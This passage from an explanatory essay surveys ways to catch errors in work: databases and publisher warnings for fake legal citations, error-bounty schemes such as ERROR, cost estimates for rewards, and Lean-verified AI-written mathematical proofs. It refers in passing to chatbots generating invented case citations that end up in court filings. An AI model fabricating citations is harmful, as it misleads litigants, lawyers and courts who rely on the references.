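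We have no good measurement of how much CanLII reduces false citations, but Macintosh Zheng's count of Canadian decisions shows that they still occur. A database only helps if somebody searches it, and a defendant who never opens the plaintiff's papers won't look up the cases they cite.

American publishers already keep track of many fake cases, mostly for their customers. In June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 889 decisions on Lexis that carried a warning about unverified citations, and 797 on Westlaw. Lexis plans to take readers directly to the first suspected fake in a decision and explain what is wrong with it. Judges' opinions are public, so someone could turn the fakes named in them into a free list. The list would catch only fakes that people cite again, like the invented case from Reddit in the Californian dog dispute.

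AI companies could also pay for some of the checking. Liu and colleagues propose that free chatbots verify the citations they generate, switch to a stronger model for important legal questions, or decline to answer if they aren't good enough. This would make checking almost free for the people least able to pay for it, but it would not help a tenant whose opponent used a tool without these safeguards.

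### Paying people to find errors

Software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and some scientists want to do the same for research. In Elson, Hussey and colleagues' *ERЯOR* programme, led from the University of Bern, investigators examine highly cited publications along with their data and code. They earn more for finding more serious errors. Authors who agree to the examination also receive money if their work proves reliable.

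Malte Elson, a psychologist and one of the founders, often points to a 2010 paper on government debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that the paper encouraged austerity policies in Europe. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two colleagues showed that the paper's spreadsheet had left several countries out of an average. A paid investigator with the data might have found this error much sooner, whereas an existence check would never have found it.

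One aim of the programme is to estimate whether paying for error detection is worth the money. The organisers would have to compare the running costs with the cost of leaving errors in place, including later grants for research that builds on them. Evidence from software is limited. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's rewards, says that little is known about how payments affect the results.

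Rewards for finding errors have to be large when errors are rare. The Lancet audit's latest rate was one affected paper in 277. If each paper has 40 references and each reference takes two minutes to check, a person would need about 370 hours to find one affected paper. At $20 an hour, the reward would have to be around $7,400. Software could do most of the searching, but people would still have to check its warnings.

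A similar reward could attract strangers to check court filings. If one filing in ten were careless and a $175 lookup caught half of those, finding each one would take 20 lookups on average and cost $3,500. That is more than was at stake in at least half of the default judgments in the ten-county study. A court would get more for its money by running the lookup itself.

Consent is a further obstacle. Authors must agree before ERROR's investigators examine their work, according to The Transmitter's *bounty hunting for blunders*. Their agreement gives the investigators access to data and code that an outsider might never see, but a careless author can decline. A landlord's lawyer whose brief cites an invented case would presumably decline too.

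### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, the producer can sometimes supply a test that is easy to run along with the work. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two numbers computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the grid's width. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any such power.

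Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that this certifies them to a standard well beyond what journals normally demand. A Lean proof states every definition and step in a formal language, and a small core program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, whether or not they understand the mathematics or trust the company.

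The same test works on proofs that nobody could check by hand. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, and that the Lean version of the proof runs to 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than 600 days.

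A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its title suggests. Lean's conventions can surprise a newcomer. For example, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0 when both are declared as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A theorem that relies on such a subtraction could be formally correct but not mean what its author intended. The reader must therefore read the final statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Lean can also list the assumptions a proof depends on, so the reader can see whether someone has added an extra one.

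The written paper needs its own check, since it may differ slightly from the Lean version. The two VP ≠ VNP papers make the same headline claim but prove different bounds, and Anthropic's bound is stronger. Lean doesn't check whether the introduction describes earlier work fairly or whether the papers in the reference list exist.

When an argument has no formal version, people have to check it. In the same week, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a fast new method for a classic problem about connecting the points of a network as cheaply as possible. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, carefully verified the argument themselves, and then simplified it. A reader still has to trust their check or repeat it.

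A legal brief could include a partial test of this kind. For each citation, the lawyer would supply a copy of the opinion, the page number and the exact words relied on, and a program would confirm that the words appear on that page, much as the Default Assistant does with debt papers. A policy report could include its data and code so that anyone could rerun its calculations.

Neither test would check the central claim. No formal rule defines when a passage in one opinion supports an argument about a different dispute, and Verma's three trained analysts sometimes disagreed about it. Rerunning a report's code would not show whether the data collectors counted the right things. Even if every copy were attached and every quotation confirmed, the tenant would still have to read and judge 29 passages, at about 20 minutes each.
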